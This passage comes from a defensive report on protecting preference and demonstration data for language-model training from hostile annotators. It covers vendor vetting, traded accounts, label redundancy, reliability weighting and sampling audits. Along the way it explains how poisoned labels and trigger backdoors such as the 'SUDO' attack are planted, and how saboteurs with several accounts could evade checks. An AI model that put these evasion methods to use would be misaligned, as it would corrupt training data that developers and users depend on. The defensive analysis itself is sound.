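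The ban on detectors is sensible. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 annotators use AI, and a detector catches 80% of them but flags 5% of the honest annotators. It would flag 800 cheats and 450 honest people, so more than a third of the accusations would be false.

Under the rule of silence, an honest worker who writes like a chatbot can't answer an accusation of using one, and the vendor doesn't learn how often its reviewers are wrong. The vendor could measure their error rate by mixing unmarked test items into their queues, some written by people under supervision and some by a chatbot.

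Deliberate sabotage is much rarer in the public record. In one anonymous account, a contractor who had trained models for various AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose, and at other times chose at random without paying attention. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

That doubt seems justified for sabotage spread thinly over ordinary work. On vendor A's drug question, 60% of honest annotators prefer the cautious answer. If one of 300 annotators with equal workloads always chose the other answer, the cautious answer would still win 59.8% of comparisons, and the trained model would still give it about 98% of the time. The same person could do far more harm by concentrating on a rare subject or by writing demonstrations.

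### Pay, time limits and motive

Working conditions give annotators reasons to rush and some reasons for resentment. CWA's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is based on a survey of 160 US data workers by a union and the advocacy group TechEquity. The workers' median pay was $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Most (87%) regularly received tasks they lacked adequate training for. About half (52%) thought they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% thought it would replace their own.

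The union has an interest in these results, and the answers don't show that anyone corrupted data because of the conditions they describe. But more than half of the workers who had a target time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and too little time directly causes bad labels. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a project where the client drastically cut the time for each task and workers lost their pay for any task that ran over. Those terms give even an honest annotator a strong incentive to guess or use a chatbot.

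A developer can therefore reduce misconduct before it vets anyone, by paying workers for waiting time and basing time limits on how long careful people take. This would do little to stop a committed saboteur, but it would leave fewer careless and AI-written items among which sabotage could go unnoticed.

### Ownership and conflicts of interest

An ownership check should reveal whether a competitor, a hostile government or anyone else with an interest in the model can influence the vendor. Such an owner could read the developer's plans or have the vendor's staff change the training data.

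In the best-known case, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports that Meta invested $14.3 billion and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on its own AI.

According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025), customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products so that its workers could label data for them. Five unnamed sources said Meta's competitors feared exposing their research priorities. Google had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year, but within days of news of the Meta deal, it was talking to several other vendors. Microsoft was also pulling back from Scale, and xAI was looking to leave.

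The deal was probably not the only reason for these departures. Google had been trying for over a year to spread its work among more vendors. OpenAI's chief financial officer said just after the deal that the company would keep working with Scale. Days later, a spokesperson said OpenAI was ending the relationship, and had begun doing so before the deal, because it needed more specialized expertise.

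The customers reportedly worried about secrecy. Neither report alleges that Meta altered or tried to alter a competitor's training data. But a person with enough access to copy a customer's project may also be able to edit it, so the change of ownership should also prompt developers to check the integrity of the data they receive.

A check at the start of a contract would have missed this, since Scale had been in business for nine years before Meta bought its stake. The developer needs the vendor to give notice of any large investment or change of control, and the right to leave. Google could apparently leave quickly because of how labeling contracts are structured, according to two sources who spoke to Reuters.

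Leaving a vendor quickly has its own risks. The chief executive of Handshake, one of Scale's competitors, said demand tripled overnight. He had an interest in saying so, but any vendor that suddenly has to hire thousands of people will be tempted to skip checks. A developer is safer if it has already vetted a second vendor and gives it some work in normal times. It could also hire annotators directly, as Mercor's chief executive said many AI companies wanted to do, but it would then have to vet them itself.

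### Subcontractors

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who answered an advertisement from Crossing Hurdles that led her to Mercor's website. After an AI interviewed her, she joined several hundred people who wrote sample questions, ideal answers and scoring criteria. Managers called the customer "the client" and never told her whose model she was training.

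The developer should require a list of every firm that recruits, manages or pays its annotators, and the right to reject any firm on the list. This stops a vendor from quietly passing work to a company the developer has never examined or has already turned down.

However, the list covers only subcontracting that the vendor knows about. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how people with verified accounts in rich countries hand the work to someone in a poorer country and split the pay. The vendor's records then show the account holder, and no contract names the person who does the work.

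Hiding the developer's name from annotators makes it somewhat harder to sabotage a particular company, though a chatbot's answers may reveal who made it. The secrecy also prevents annotators who see cheating from reporting it to the developer. The developer could set up an independent address for such reports without disclosing its name.

### Identity and location

Identity checks are meant to confirm that the person doing the work is the one who passed the vendor's tests, and to stop banned workers from returning under new names. Outlier, Scale's platform for AI trainers, verifies a phone number and asks for identity documents and tax details.

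To test how people get around this, an AlgorithmWatch reporter joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members under a Spanish surname. A man with a Kenyan phone number asked for the reporter's address and phone number so that he could open an Outlier account in Spain. The man connected through a residential proxy, which makes internet traffic appear to come from an ordinary home and is harder to detect than a commercial VPN. Outlier sent a text message to the reporter's Spanish phone and then asked for a photo ID, and the reporter stopped there. The man claimed to get ten false accounts ready for work each day.

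The reporters also tried to buy an account. They paid a seller $100, but he demanded another $50 without handing anything over. When they posed as an account owner looking for someone to do the work, six people in Kenya responded. One showed them a Canadian account he said he had used the week before in exchange for half its earnings. Another complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

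These people were trying to make a deal, so they may have inflated their numbers. The reporters never obtained a working account. The trade itself is well documented. Briefly's *AI training is booming*, citing Business Insider, reports at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real and fake accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content.

The buyers wanted the higher pay that vendors offer in Europe and North America, and nothing in this reporting shows that a saboteur bought an account. A worker in Nairobi who solves math problems on an Italian account may do them very well. But the vendor doesn't know who that worker is, and someone malicious could buy an account from the same sellers. When AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether malicious actors could access sensitive material this way, the company didn't answer directly. It said that every contributor must pass identity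 verification and that it promptly investigates suspicious accounts.

Buying accounts in bulk would also defeat checks that look for unusual behavior by a single worker. Rando and Tramèr had to alter 2,127 comparisons before their trigger changed the main model. An attacker with 40 accounts would need to alter about 53 comparisons from each, which would take less than five hours per account at five minutes a comparison.

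An identity check at sign-up shows only that a real person was present at the time. Repeating a face check at random during the work would catch most people who buy accounts, although an account's original owner who takes half the pay might stay available to pass it. These checks also create sensitive records. Contractors suing Mercor over its data breach allege that it may have exposed their Social Security numbers, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. European law may also limit these checks. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*, relays complaints to data-protection authorities about Outlier, partly over its biometric checks. That account is a summary credited to ChatGPT, and the complaints remain allegations.

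Some vendors have tried to exclude whole countries. Scale's internal memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from places including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela, according to Inc.'s reporting in 2025. A ban like this punishes honest workers and gives them a reason to buy an account, and dishonest workers can get around it with a residential proxy.

### Skill tests

The same reporting, summarized in Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, covers what happened when Scale apparently skipped other checks. Scale was supposed to staff Bulba Experts, a program for Google's AI, with specialists. Internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024 describe a flood of spam, including gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT. Former contractors said the people who submitted it often got paid.

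A former manager who approved work on Remotasks, another Scale platform, said that nobody did background checks or verified the degrees that clients required. Scale's staffing team once sent the manager 800 spammers, who filled every task with junk. Some of those Scale caught used VPNs to come back. Supervisors were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, the kind of AI-text detector that reviewers on OpenAI's projects may no longer use.

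Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had removed spam before delivering data to customers. If so, Google paid for a slow and wasteful process but received clean data. The published accounts don't show how much spam reached customers.

Mercor now screens applicants with an automated video interview and claims to accept only 1% to 2% of them. That rate is weak evidence of good selection, because it also depends on how many unsuitable people apply. According to bianet, applicants trade advice online about how to pass, and people with doctorates say they can't tell why they failed.

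OpenAI described a more informative test in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked model responses, and researchers compared the results with their own. Applicants also wrote responses to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded. The researchers aimed for about 75% agreement and an average grade of six out of seven. Labelers who hadn't taken the test agreed with one another slightly more often than those who had, so the test didn't visibly improve agreement, though screening has other purposes too.

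A short test also does little to stop anyone who can retake it under another name. The next table assumes a test of 20 two-choice comparisons with a pass mark of 15.

| How often the applicant agrees with the researchers | Passes on one attempt | Passes at least once in three | Passes at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, by guessing | 2% | 6% | 19% |
| 70% | 42% | 80% | over 99% |
| 85% | 93% | over 99% | over 99% |

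An applicant who guesses on the test is unlikely to pass with one account but has a fair chance with ten. A longer test or new questions for each attempt would help, but the vendor first has to know that the accounts belong to the same applicant.

A competent saboteur can pass even a perfect skill test by answering honestly until the real work begins. Hidden test questions continue the check during the job, but they also measure only ability, so a worker who passes them could still mislabel other items on purpose.

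### Access rights

Once people are working, the vendor can limit what they see and change. China has the most detailed public rules on this. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, is the draft of China's annotation standard GB/T 45674-2025. Under the draft, annotators can open only the data for their assigned tasks. The vendor must cancel a worker's access as soon as it withdraws their qualification over a security problem, and it should keep safety-related annotations in a separate database with its own access rules.

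These limits stop an annotator from searching the dataset for the most useful items to corrupt. Pathmanathan and colleagues' attacks on DPO were much more efficient when they chose items this way. Assigning tasks at random would go further than the draft by keeping workers from picking their subjects.

Limiting access can't prevent workers from doing harm with the access their jobs require. Some workers have to write demonstrations, and someone has to administer the database. Cancelling a banned worker's account also achieves little if they have another one.

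Some vendors monitor activity on workers' own computers. Mercor required one worker, Katya, to pass a background check and install monitoring software before she could start. Such software may catch someone copying text from a chatbot in another window, but it would miss someone using a chatbot on a phone.

### Contract terms

A contract with an annotator can forbid AI use and account sharing, and it gives the vendor clear grounds for removing people. But it is a weak deterrent, because the main penalty is losing a job that may end without warning anyway, as Katya's first project did within days of her starting. A person who works on a bought account also never agreed to the terms.

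The contract between developer and vendor matters more, since the vendor has money and a reputation to lose. It should cover notice of new owners, control over subcontractors, annotators' time limits and pay, and when the developer can reject a delivery. The Chinese draft offers a possible rule for rejection, which invalidates a whole batch of safety annotations if more than 5% of them break the requirements.

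That rule may suit careless work, but it is far too lenient for deliberate manipulation. Rando and Tramèr misled reward models by poisoning a share of comparisons that was a tenth of the draft's limit, and Souly and colleagues needed an even smaller share of their largest dataset. The draft is stricter about ordinary annotations, where one illegal or harmful item in a sample invalidates the batch, but a poisoned item need not look harmful. A contract should therefore have a separate clause for suspected manipulation that applies from the first confirmed item.

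Strict penalties can also discourage vendors from reporting manipulated data. A vendor that loses payment for a whole batch whenever it reports a problem has good reason to fix the items it found and say nothing. The developer might learn more if it still paid for the honest work in a batch after the vendor reported manipulation.

### The right to inspect

A developer that relies on a vendor's questionnaire answers can't tell whether the vendor actually carries out the checks it describes. The Chinese draft lists what an inspector should examine, including training and exam records, annotation software logs, and evidence that people kept to their assigned roles. The inspector also interviews randomly chosen annotators about the rules and reviews their work.

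The interviews are probably the most useful part, if the developer chooses the names from the list of active accounts. If somebody other than the registered person operates 5% of the accounts, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The inspector could video call these workers with little notice and ask them to explain a task they finished that morning. A registered person who lets somebody else do the work would pass an identity check but might have trouble explaining the task.

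An inspection can miss problems if the vendor has time to prepare or chooses whom the inspector meets. The vendor may also refuse to show records that would reveal other customers' projects. If the annotators work in the developer's own software, as Sama's apparently did for Meta, the developer has the logs and less need to ask for records, though the logs won't show who was typing.

### What developers disclose

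Developers have published more about annotators' skills than about their identities. OpenAI described its screening test in 2022. In 2023, Meta described four tests for Llama 2's annotators, which covered language skills, judgments on sensitive topics, ranking and writing. Anthropic wrote in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (the report accompanying their release) that it uses data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It said it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and commit to safe workplaces.

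Anthropic's commitment could reduce resentment and haste, but an outsider can't tell from it whether a platform knows who its workers are. None of the three descriptions covers the vendor's owners, its subcontractors, traded accounts or a right to inspect. Recent reporting on contractors for OpenAI, Google and Meta includes no current statement of how these companies vet vendors on these points. The companies may well address them in private contracts, but a customer or assessor would have to ask to find out.

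### What standards and regulators ask for

The Chinese draft requires far more documentation. Annotators must have safety training, pass a recorded exam and retake it periodically. The draft also divides the work among annotators, reviewers, arbitrators who settle disagreements, and supervisors who make spot checks. Nobody may hold more than one of these roles in the same task, which prevents people from approving their own labels. But a person with two accounts could fill two roles, and the draft's only safeguard against that is a general requirement to authenticate users. The draft has no rule on a vendor's ownership or subcontractors, and its section on staff doesn't require background checks.

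The draft's idea of safety also differs from a Western developer's. CSET notes that it includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule, so some of the training teaches annotators what the model must not say about politics. China issued the final standard in April 2025, but CSET had seen no public copy of the full text by October 2025, and the final rules may differ from the draft. The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended.

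The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which applies only to companies that sign it, includes a general requirement to protect against insiders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites a provision on insider threats that also covers theft and sabotage by AI models. Signatories must also describe all their security measures to the EU's AI Office.

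Delaney and colleagues propose that developers report information about insiders, including background checks for high-risk roles, security violations by employees and contractors, the number of people flagged as risks, and the number of contractors at each level of access. They recommend sending this to regulators in confidence, because publishing details of the defenses could help an insider avoid them. If a developer publishes nothing about its vetting, that is therefore only weak evidence that it does none.

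In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that "sophisticated insiders" are out of scope for ASL-3, one of its security standards, because stopping them would take investments beyond what it has achieved so far. If a leading developer can't yet defend against such insiders in its own systems, it would be unwise to assume that a vendor can do so among thousands of freelancers.

Developers' public frameworks for managing catastrophic risks could in principle include rules for data vendors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve such frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. A specific promise in a framework would have some legal force, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million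 for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

Delaney and colleagues' current definition of an insider leaves a large gap. It covers employees and contractors with privileged access to a developer's internal models, and they leave out harm insiders could do in other ways. This excludes an annotator who only sees two responses on a vendor's website. A developer could follow their template exactly and report a background check on every engineer who can reach the model, without mentioning the ten thousand people who write and label its training data.

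## Dividing the work so that one person's label counts for little

Some hostile annotators will pass vetting, so a developer should also arrange the work to limit the harm they can do. The developer can control which items each annotator gets, how many people judge each item, and how much of a dataset comes from any one person.

### Random assignment

The cheapest measure is to assign tasks at random instead of letting annotators choose them. In an earlier example, an annotator put 1,000 hostile labels into 4,000 comparisons about drug interactions, and the trained model then gave the cautious answer 12% of the time. If the software had spread those 1,000 labels at random over the delivery of 100,000, about 40 would have been about drug interactions, and the model would have given the cautious answer about 98% of the time, as it does when all the labels are honest.

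Random assignment protects specialist work less. If only ten pediatricians can judge questions about children's doses, one hostile pediatrician supplies 10% of the labels on that subject, no matter how the software distributes the tasks.

### Different people for writing and judging

The "SUDO" attack needed the same person to write the prompt and rank the responses, as Anthropic's annotators did. In a footnote, Rando and Tramèr suggest giving the two tasks to different annotators. They note that Anthropic hadn't explored this because it got good results with a single annotator.

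This idea was proposed without a test, but a simple calculation suggests it would help. Suppose 5% of annotators are hostile, all of them put the trigger in their prompts, and a randomly chosen second person judges the responses. Only 5% of the prompts with the trigger then reach a hostile judge. Comparisons with both the trigger and a false label make up 0.25% of the data, and honest labels on prompts with the trigger outnumber false ones 19 to one. If judges could pick their own tasks, this protection would disappear, because accomplices could look for the trigger and choose those prompts.

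Separating writing from judging is awkward when the conversation continues from whichever response the writer chose. A second person could judge the responses afterward but would have to read the whole conversation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports about four comparisons in a typical conversation, so one reading could produce about four labels.

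### Three labels per item

Suppose that three annotators judge each comparison and the majority decides. As before, 5% of annotators are hostile, and they always choose the worse response. On clear-cut items, where honest annotators never err, the result is wrong only if at least two of the three annotators are hostile:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

That is 0.7% of items, compared with 5% if one person judged each.

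On hard items, suppose that each honest annotator errs 16% of the time, which is the rate that could explain the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors. The chance that any one label is wrong is then

q = 0.95 × 0.16 + 0.05 = 0.202

and the majority is wrong with a probability of 3q² − 2q³, or 10.6%. Without hostile annotators it would be wrong 6.9% of the time, so they add 3.7 percentage points of wrong results. With a single label per item they would add 4.2. Tripling the labels therefore removes 86% of the hostile annotators' effect on clear-cut items but only 11% on hard ones.

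This is because a hostile annotator can win the vote on a hard item if an honest colleague makes a mistake, but needs a hostile colleague to win on a clear-cut one. If one of the three annotators is hostile, the majority is wrong whenever either of the other two errs, which happens 29% of the time. Such cases account for 3.1 of the 3.7 points.

The next table gives the percentage points of wrong results that the same 5% would add at other honest error rates.

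| Honest error rate | One label | Three labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 4.8 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 16% | 4.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.9 |

When honest annotators err more than about 21% of the time, a small hostile group does more damage with three labels per item than with one. Redundancy is still worthwhile at those error rates because three labels reduce the total share of wrong results in the bottom row from 33.5% to 26.1%, but all of that gain comes from correcting honest mistakes.

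Clearer questions can lower the error rate. If every pair had a right answer, the agreement rates in *Safe RLHF* would imply an error rate of 26%, above the 21% mark, when labelers answered one overall question, and 19%, below it, when they judged only helpfulness.

All these figures assume that annotators err independently and that the software assigns them at random. Honest annotators who misread the same guideline will make the same mistakes. If hostile annotators can choose their items, they will vote the same way on the same ones. With 5% of the labels, they could cast two of the three votes on 7.5% of the items, which is more than the 5% they would decide if each item had only one label.

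### Limits on each person and each vendor

A cap on each person's share forces an attacker to recruit help or open more accounts. If nobody may supply more than 0.1% of the comparisons, an attacker needs five accounts to reach the 0.5% that misled Rando and Tramèr's reward models, and 50 to reach the 5% that changed the main model. In a project with a million comparisons, each annotator could label 1,000, which is about two weeks' work at five minutes per comparison. In a dataset the size of Rando and Tramèr's, the limit would be 42, so the vendor would have to recruit and train a thousand people for half a day's work each.

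Anthropic did roughly the opposite in 2022, when it chose its long-term annotators from among the most prolific. It hoped that varied data would serve it as well as a smaller, more intensively checked set.

For demonstrations, the cap on each person's contribution should be a fixed number, perhaps 40, rather than a percentage, because Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples whatever the size of the dataset. For both kinds of data, the developer also needs a cap within each sensitive subject. Otherwise, one person could stay under the overall limit and still write most of the material on children's doses.

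Splitting work between vendors limits what a corrupt or hacked vendor can do, but how much depends on how the work is split. If three vendors each label a third of the items, one of them can falsify a third of the dataset. If each vendor instead supplies one of the three votes on every item, a corrupt one can't change the result on any clear-cut item by itself, though it can raise the share of wrong results on hard items from 7% to 29%. The drawback is that all three vendors see every prompt. The split also doesn't help against a person who has registered with all three.

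### Hidden test questions

Developers and vendors can also mix items with known answers into the ordinary work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that the answers to these items must be certain and that the items must look like the rest of the work. They found candidates by selecting the comparisons on which a reward model was most confident. On most of the six public datasets they tried, the model agreed with the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where its confidence was highest. They suggest that experts then remove the doubtful candidates.

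A trial with 90 annotators compared realistic test questions with obvious attention checks, which told people which option to select. It measured the gap in accuracy on ordinary items between annotators who got every test question right and those who missed at least one. The gap was wider with the realistic questions, so they were better at distinguishing good annotators from bad ones.

Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of test questions, or up to a hundred, because annotators who compare notes will soon recognize the questions in a smaller set that everyone gets. Adding questions helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest, since annotators who know the pass mark adjust their effort to it. In Liu and colleagues' model, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions, so going from 25 questions to 100 cuts the variance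 by a factor of only about 2.4.

Hidden test questions are much better at catching carelessness than sabotage. If drug interactions make up 4% of the work, 50 randomly chosen test questions will include two about them on average, and there is a 13% chance of none. An annotator who lies only about drug interactions could easily pass. So could one who lies only on close calls, because good test questions have clear answers. The developer should put extra test questions into the subjects where false labels would do the most harm. It can't test people this way on prompts they write themselves, which is another reason to separate writing from judging.

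Another check is to give annotators some items twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose this because annotators can legitimately disagree with an expert, and because on three of four datasets an expert would have to examine roughly 100 to 500 items to assess one annotator reliably. In their model, careless annotators contradict themselves more often. But they assume that annotators have no bad intent, and repeated items would not expose a saboteur who consistently prefers the reassuring answer.

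### Estimating who is reliable

A developer with several labels per item can give better annotators more weight, even if it has no known answers to check them against. The standard method comes from medicine, where several people may record the same patient's condition differently. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers. Labeling firms also use this method, and Toloka documents a software version on its *DawidSkene* page.

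The method alternates between two steps. It estimates the probability of each possible answer to each item from the annotators' current error rates, then re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities, and it repeats this until the numbers settle. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) gives the rule for choosing the final label of an item:

ŷ = the label c with the largest value of log π_c + Σ_m log h_m(g_m, c)

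Here π_c is how common label c is, g_m is the label that annotator m gave, and h_m(g_m, c) is the estimated probability that m gives that label when the truth is c. If there are only two labels, both equally common, and each annotator is equally accurate on both, the rule becomes a vote in which an annotator who is right with probability a has weight log(a/(1 − a)).

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe all judge the same 200 comparisons.

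| Who agreed | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| All three | 107 |
| Ana and Ben, against Chloe | 47 |
| Ana and Chloe, against Ben | 29 |
| Ben and Chloe, against Ana | 17 |

If the method starts by treating the majority as correct, Ana seems to be right 91.5% of the time, Ben 85.5% and Chloe 76.5%. Repeating the two steps moves these estimates to 95%, 80% and 70%, which correspond to weights of 2.94, 1.39 and 0.85. Ana's weight now exceeds the other two combined, so the method picks her answer over the majority's on the 17 comparisons where she disagreed with both Ben and Chloe. It gives her answer a 67% chance of being right on each of them.

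The method handles a crude saboteur well. A labeler who is wrong 90% of the time gets a weight of −2.2, so each of their votes counts as evidence for the response they voted against.

### One person with many accounts

The method relies on annotators making errors independently. Suppose that "Ben" and "Chloe" are two accounts run by one person, who answers correctly on 90% of the comparisons and lies on the 10% that concern drugs. Ana is honest and right 84% of the time. The two accounts always agree, so the method rates both as perfect. Ana agrees with them only 77% of the time, so she looks like the weak annotator, and every lie becomes the final label.

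Tahmasebian and colleagues, in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning*, point out that attackers can answer some tasks reliably to look like normal workers while giving wrong answers on the tasks they target. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, designed an attack on Dawid and Skene's method, with false answers chosen to do as much damage as possible while hiding the attackers' behavior. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) warns that one person can share answers across several accounts until the system rejects the honest workers on the same task.

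Similar methods for numerical ratings have the same weakness. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) used a dataset in which 38 people had rated the sentiment of 700 documents from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per document. When hostile accounts made up 10% of the workers, the average error reached 93.69. The paper's formulas define error as a squared distance, so this probably means a shift of about ten points.

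One defense divides the people who rated an item into groups and takes the median of the groups' weighted averages. A few hostile accounts then distort only their own groups' averages. A developer with three vendors could apply the same idea by training a separate reward model on each vendor's labels and using the median of the three scores. A single corrupt vendor couldn't push that median outside the range of the other two scores.

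Random assignment rarely puts two of an attacker's accounts on the same item, but this also makes it harder to detect that the accounts belong together. If 1,000 accounts label a million comparisons, with three labels per comparison, any two accounts have only about six comparisons in common. Two honest annotators who agree 73% of the time would agree on all six in 15% of cases, so perfect agreement is weak evidence that one person controls both accounts.

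The developer could instead give everyone the same 50 hard comparisons. Two honest annotators would agree on all 50 about once in six million pairs, and 1,000 accounts form only half a million pairs. Ordinary hidden test questions wouldn't work, because honest people agree on the answers. A match could also come from two people using the same chatbot rather than one person running both accounts, and an attacker could avoid detection by varying the accounts' answers on comparisons that don't matter to the attack.

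### The price in money and in minority views

At one minute per judgment and $15 an hour, the median in CWA's survey, a million comparisons cost about $250,000 in wages with one label each and $750,000 with three. A third label can't change the result when the first two agree, so the developer can ask for one only when they disagree. If honest annotators err 16% of the time, the first two disagree on 27% of comparisons, so the developer saves about a quarter of the $750,000. The protection is the same as long as the software picks the third annotator at random. The developer could instead spend the money on more comparisons with a single label each, and it may prefer to keep extra labels for sensitive subjects.

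Combining extra labels by majority vote also underrepresents the preferences of honest minorities. Dawid and Skene's method can underrepresent them even more, because it treats an honest labeler's minority view as an error and reduces that labeler's weight on every other question.

A developer can preserve the minority's share by training on all the individual labels instead of the majority vote. But hostile annotators then keep their full 5% of the labels, and collecting extra votes no longer reduces their influence. Majority rule suits questions like whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, where a pharmacist can check the answer. For questions of tone or taste, it would be better to keep every label and use caps and random assignment to limit the hostile share.

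## Auditing deliveries by sampling

Random assignment, caps and extra labels limit what hostile annotators can do, but they don't show a developer how many false items a delivery contains. The developer can estimate that number by having people it trusts judge a random sample of the delivered items again. How large this audit sample must be depends mainly on whether the auditors can tell that an item is bad by looking at it.

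### Defects that auditors can recognize on sight

Some poisoned items are obvious, such as a demonstration that switches to German for no reason, or a comparison in which the preferred response explains how to commit a crime. Suppose that a share p of the delivery has such a defect. One random item is free of it with probability 1 − p, and n random items are all free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching at least one bad item is therefore

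1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of bad items | Sample for a 95% chance of catching one | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Rando and Tramèr misled their reward models by poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons. At that rate, a random sample of 598 comparisons has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned comparison, so 598 is a reasonable minimum sample size. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/p items, where p is the share of items that are poisoned.

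The size of the delivery barely affects these figures if the share of bad items stays the same. But Souly and colleagues found that planting a trigger through demonstrations takes a nearly fixed number of poisoned examples, so the share an attacker needs shrinks as the delivery grows. If an attacker hides 50 poisoned examples among 100,000 demonstrations, auditors have to read about 5,800 demonstrations for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At five minutes each, that takes about 480 hours, while the attacker could write the 50 examples in 25 hours.

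The formula also assumes that the developer draws each item separately. If each conversation contains about four comparisons, as in Anthropic's early data, a developer might save time by auditing 150 whole conversations instead of 600 separate comparisons. If a hostile annotator poisoned every comparison in 0.5% of the conversations, that sample would include a poisoned conversation only 53% of the time.

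A random sample covers each subject in proportion to its size, which leaves small subjects almost unchecked. Suppose a delivery of 100,000 items includes 300 about children's doses, and 75 of those are recognizably bad. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 75, auditors would need a random sample of about 3,900 items from the whole delivery, but only 11 if they sampled from that subject alone. Random samples also leave annotators who contribute little almost unchecked. A developer can therefore draw one sample from the whole delivery and add a minimum number of items from each sensitive subject and each annotator.

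### Acceptance sampling

Honest labelers also make obvious mistakes. If they make one in every 1,000 items, a sample of 598 items from an untampered delivery has a 45% chance of containing at least one. A developer that rejected every delivery with a bad item in the sample would therefore reject nearly half of these deliveries and risk losing its vendors.

Manufacturers and their customers solved a similar problem in the 1940s with acceptance sampling. The buyer inspects n items and accepts the delivery if no more than c of them are bad. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to annotated data. The buyer chooses an acceptable error rate and a higher, unacceptable one. It then chooses how often it is willing to reject a delivery at the acceptable rate by chance, and how often to accept one at the unacceptable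 rate. These four numbers determine the smallest suitable n and c. The international standard ISO 2859 has tables for this kind of inspection.

Here are two plans for large deliveries. Each has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a delivery that is at the acceptable rate and at most a 10% chance of accepting one that is at the unacceptable rate.

| Acceptable rate | Unacceptable rate | Items to inspect | Bad items allowed |
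|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 390 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1,335 | 3 |

The upper plan is suitable for catching ordinary carelessness. But it would accept an otherwise perfect delivery with 0.5% poisoned items 99.9% of the time, so passing it is almost no evidence against sabotage. The lower plan is better for detecting sabotage, but it still accepts a delivery with 0.3% bad items 43% of the time.

Auditors can often stop early with sequential sampling, in which they inspect items one at a time until the error count is clearly low or clearly high. Klie and colleagues simulated this on a dataset in which annotators had marked names, with errors in 6.4% of the sentences. They set an error rate of 1% as acceptable and 3% as unacceptable. Sequential sampling required inspecting 92 sentences on average, compared with 585 for a fixed sample. On film reviews with an error rate of 2%, between the two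 limits, it required 462 inspections instead of 682, and the verdicts were inconclusive.

Many annotation projects use far smaller samples and report only a single error rate. According to Klie and colleagues, checking 100 items from a batch of 1,000 with a 5% error rate gives an estimate of 5% plus or minus 4 points. They also warn against letting error-detection software choose the sample, because the resulting estimate may be biased. A developer can use such software to look for bad items, but should keep the items it finds separate from the random sample.

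### Flipped preference labels

An auditor can't recognize a flipped label on sight, because honest people also choose the response the auditor likes less. If two honest people disagree on 27% of comparisons, as InstructGPT's contractors roughly did, the auditor will disagree with 27% of honest labels and 73% of flipped ones. With a share f of the labels flipped, the auditor disagrees with this share of the delivery:

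0.27 × (1 − f) + 0.73 × f = 0.27 + 0.46 × f

Flipping 1% of the labels thus raises disagreement from 27% to 27.46%. To notice such a small rise, the developer needs a sample large enough that chance alone would rarely produce it. Suppose that it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing real flips. The standard approximation is

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.27 × 0.73 / (0.46 × f)²

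The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. In the last column of the next table, the top two rows are exact binomial results, and the other rows use a fuller version of the formula.

| Share of labels flipped | Disagreement with auditors | Items needed, by the formula | Items needed, more accurately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73% | 6 | 8 |
| 50% | 50% | 23 | 30 |
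| 20% | 36.2% | 144 | about 150 |
| 10% | 31.6% | 576 | about 590 |
| 5% | 29.3% | 2,304 | about 2,340 |
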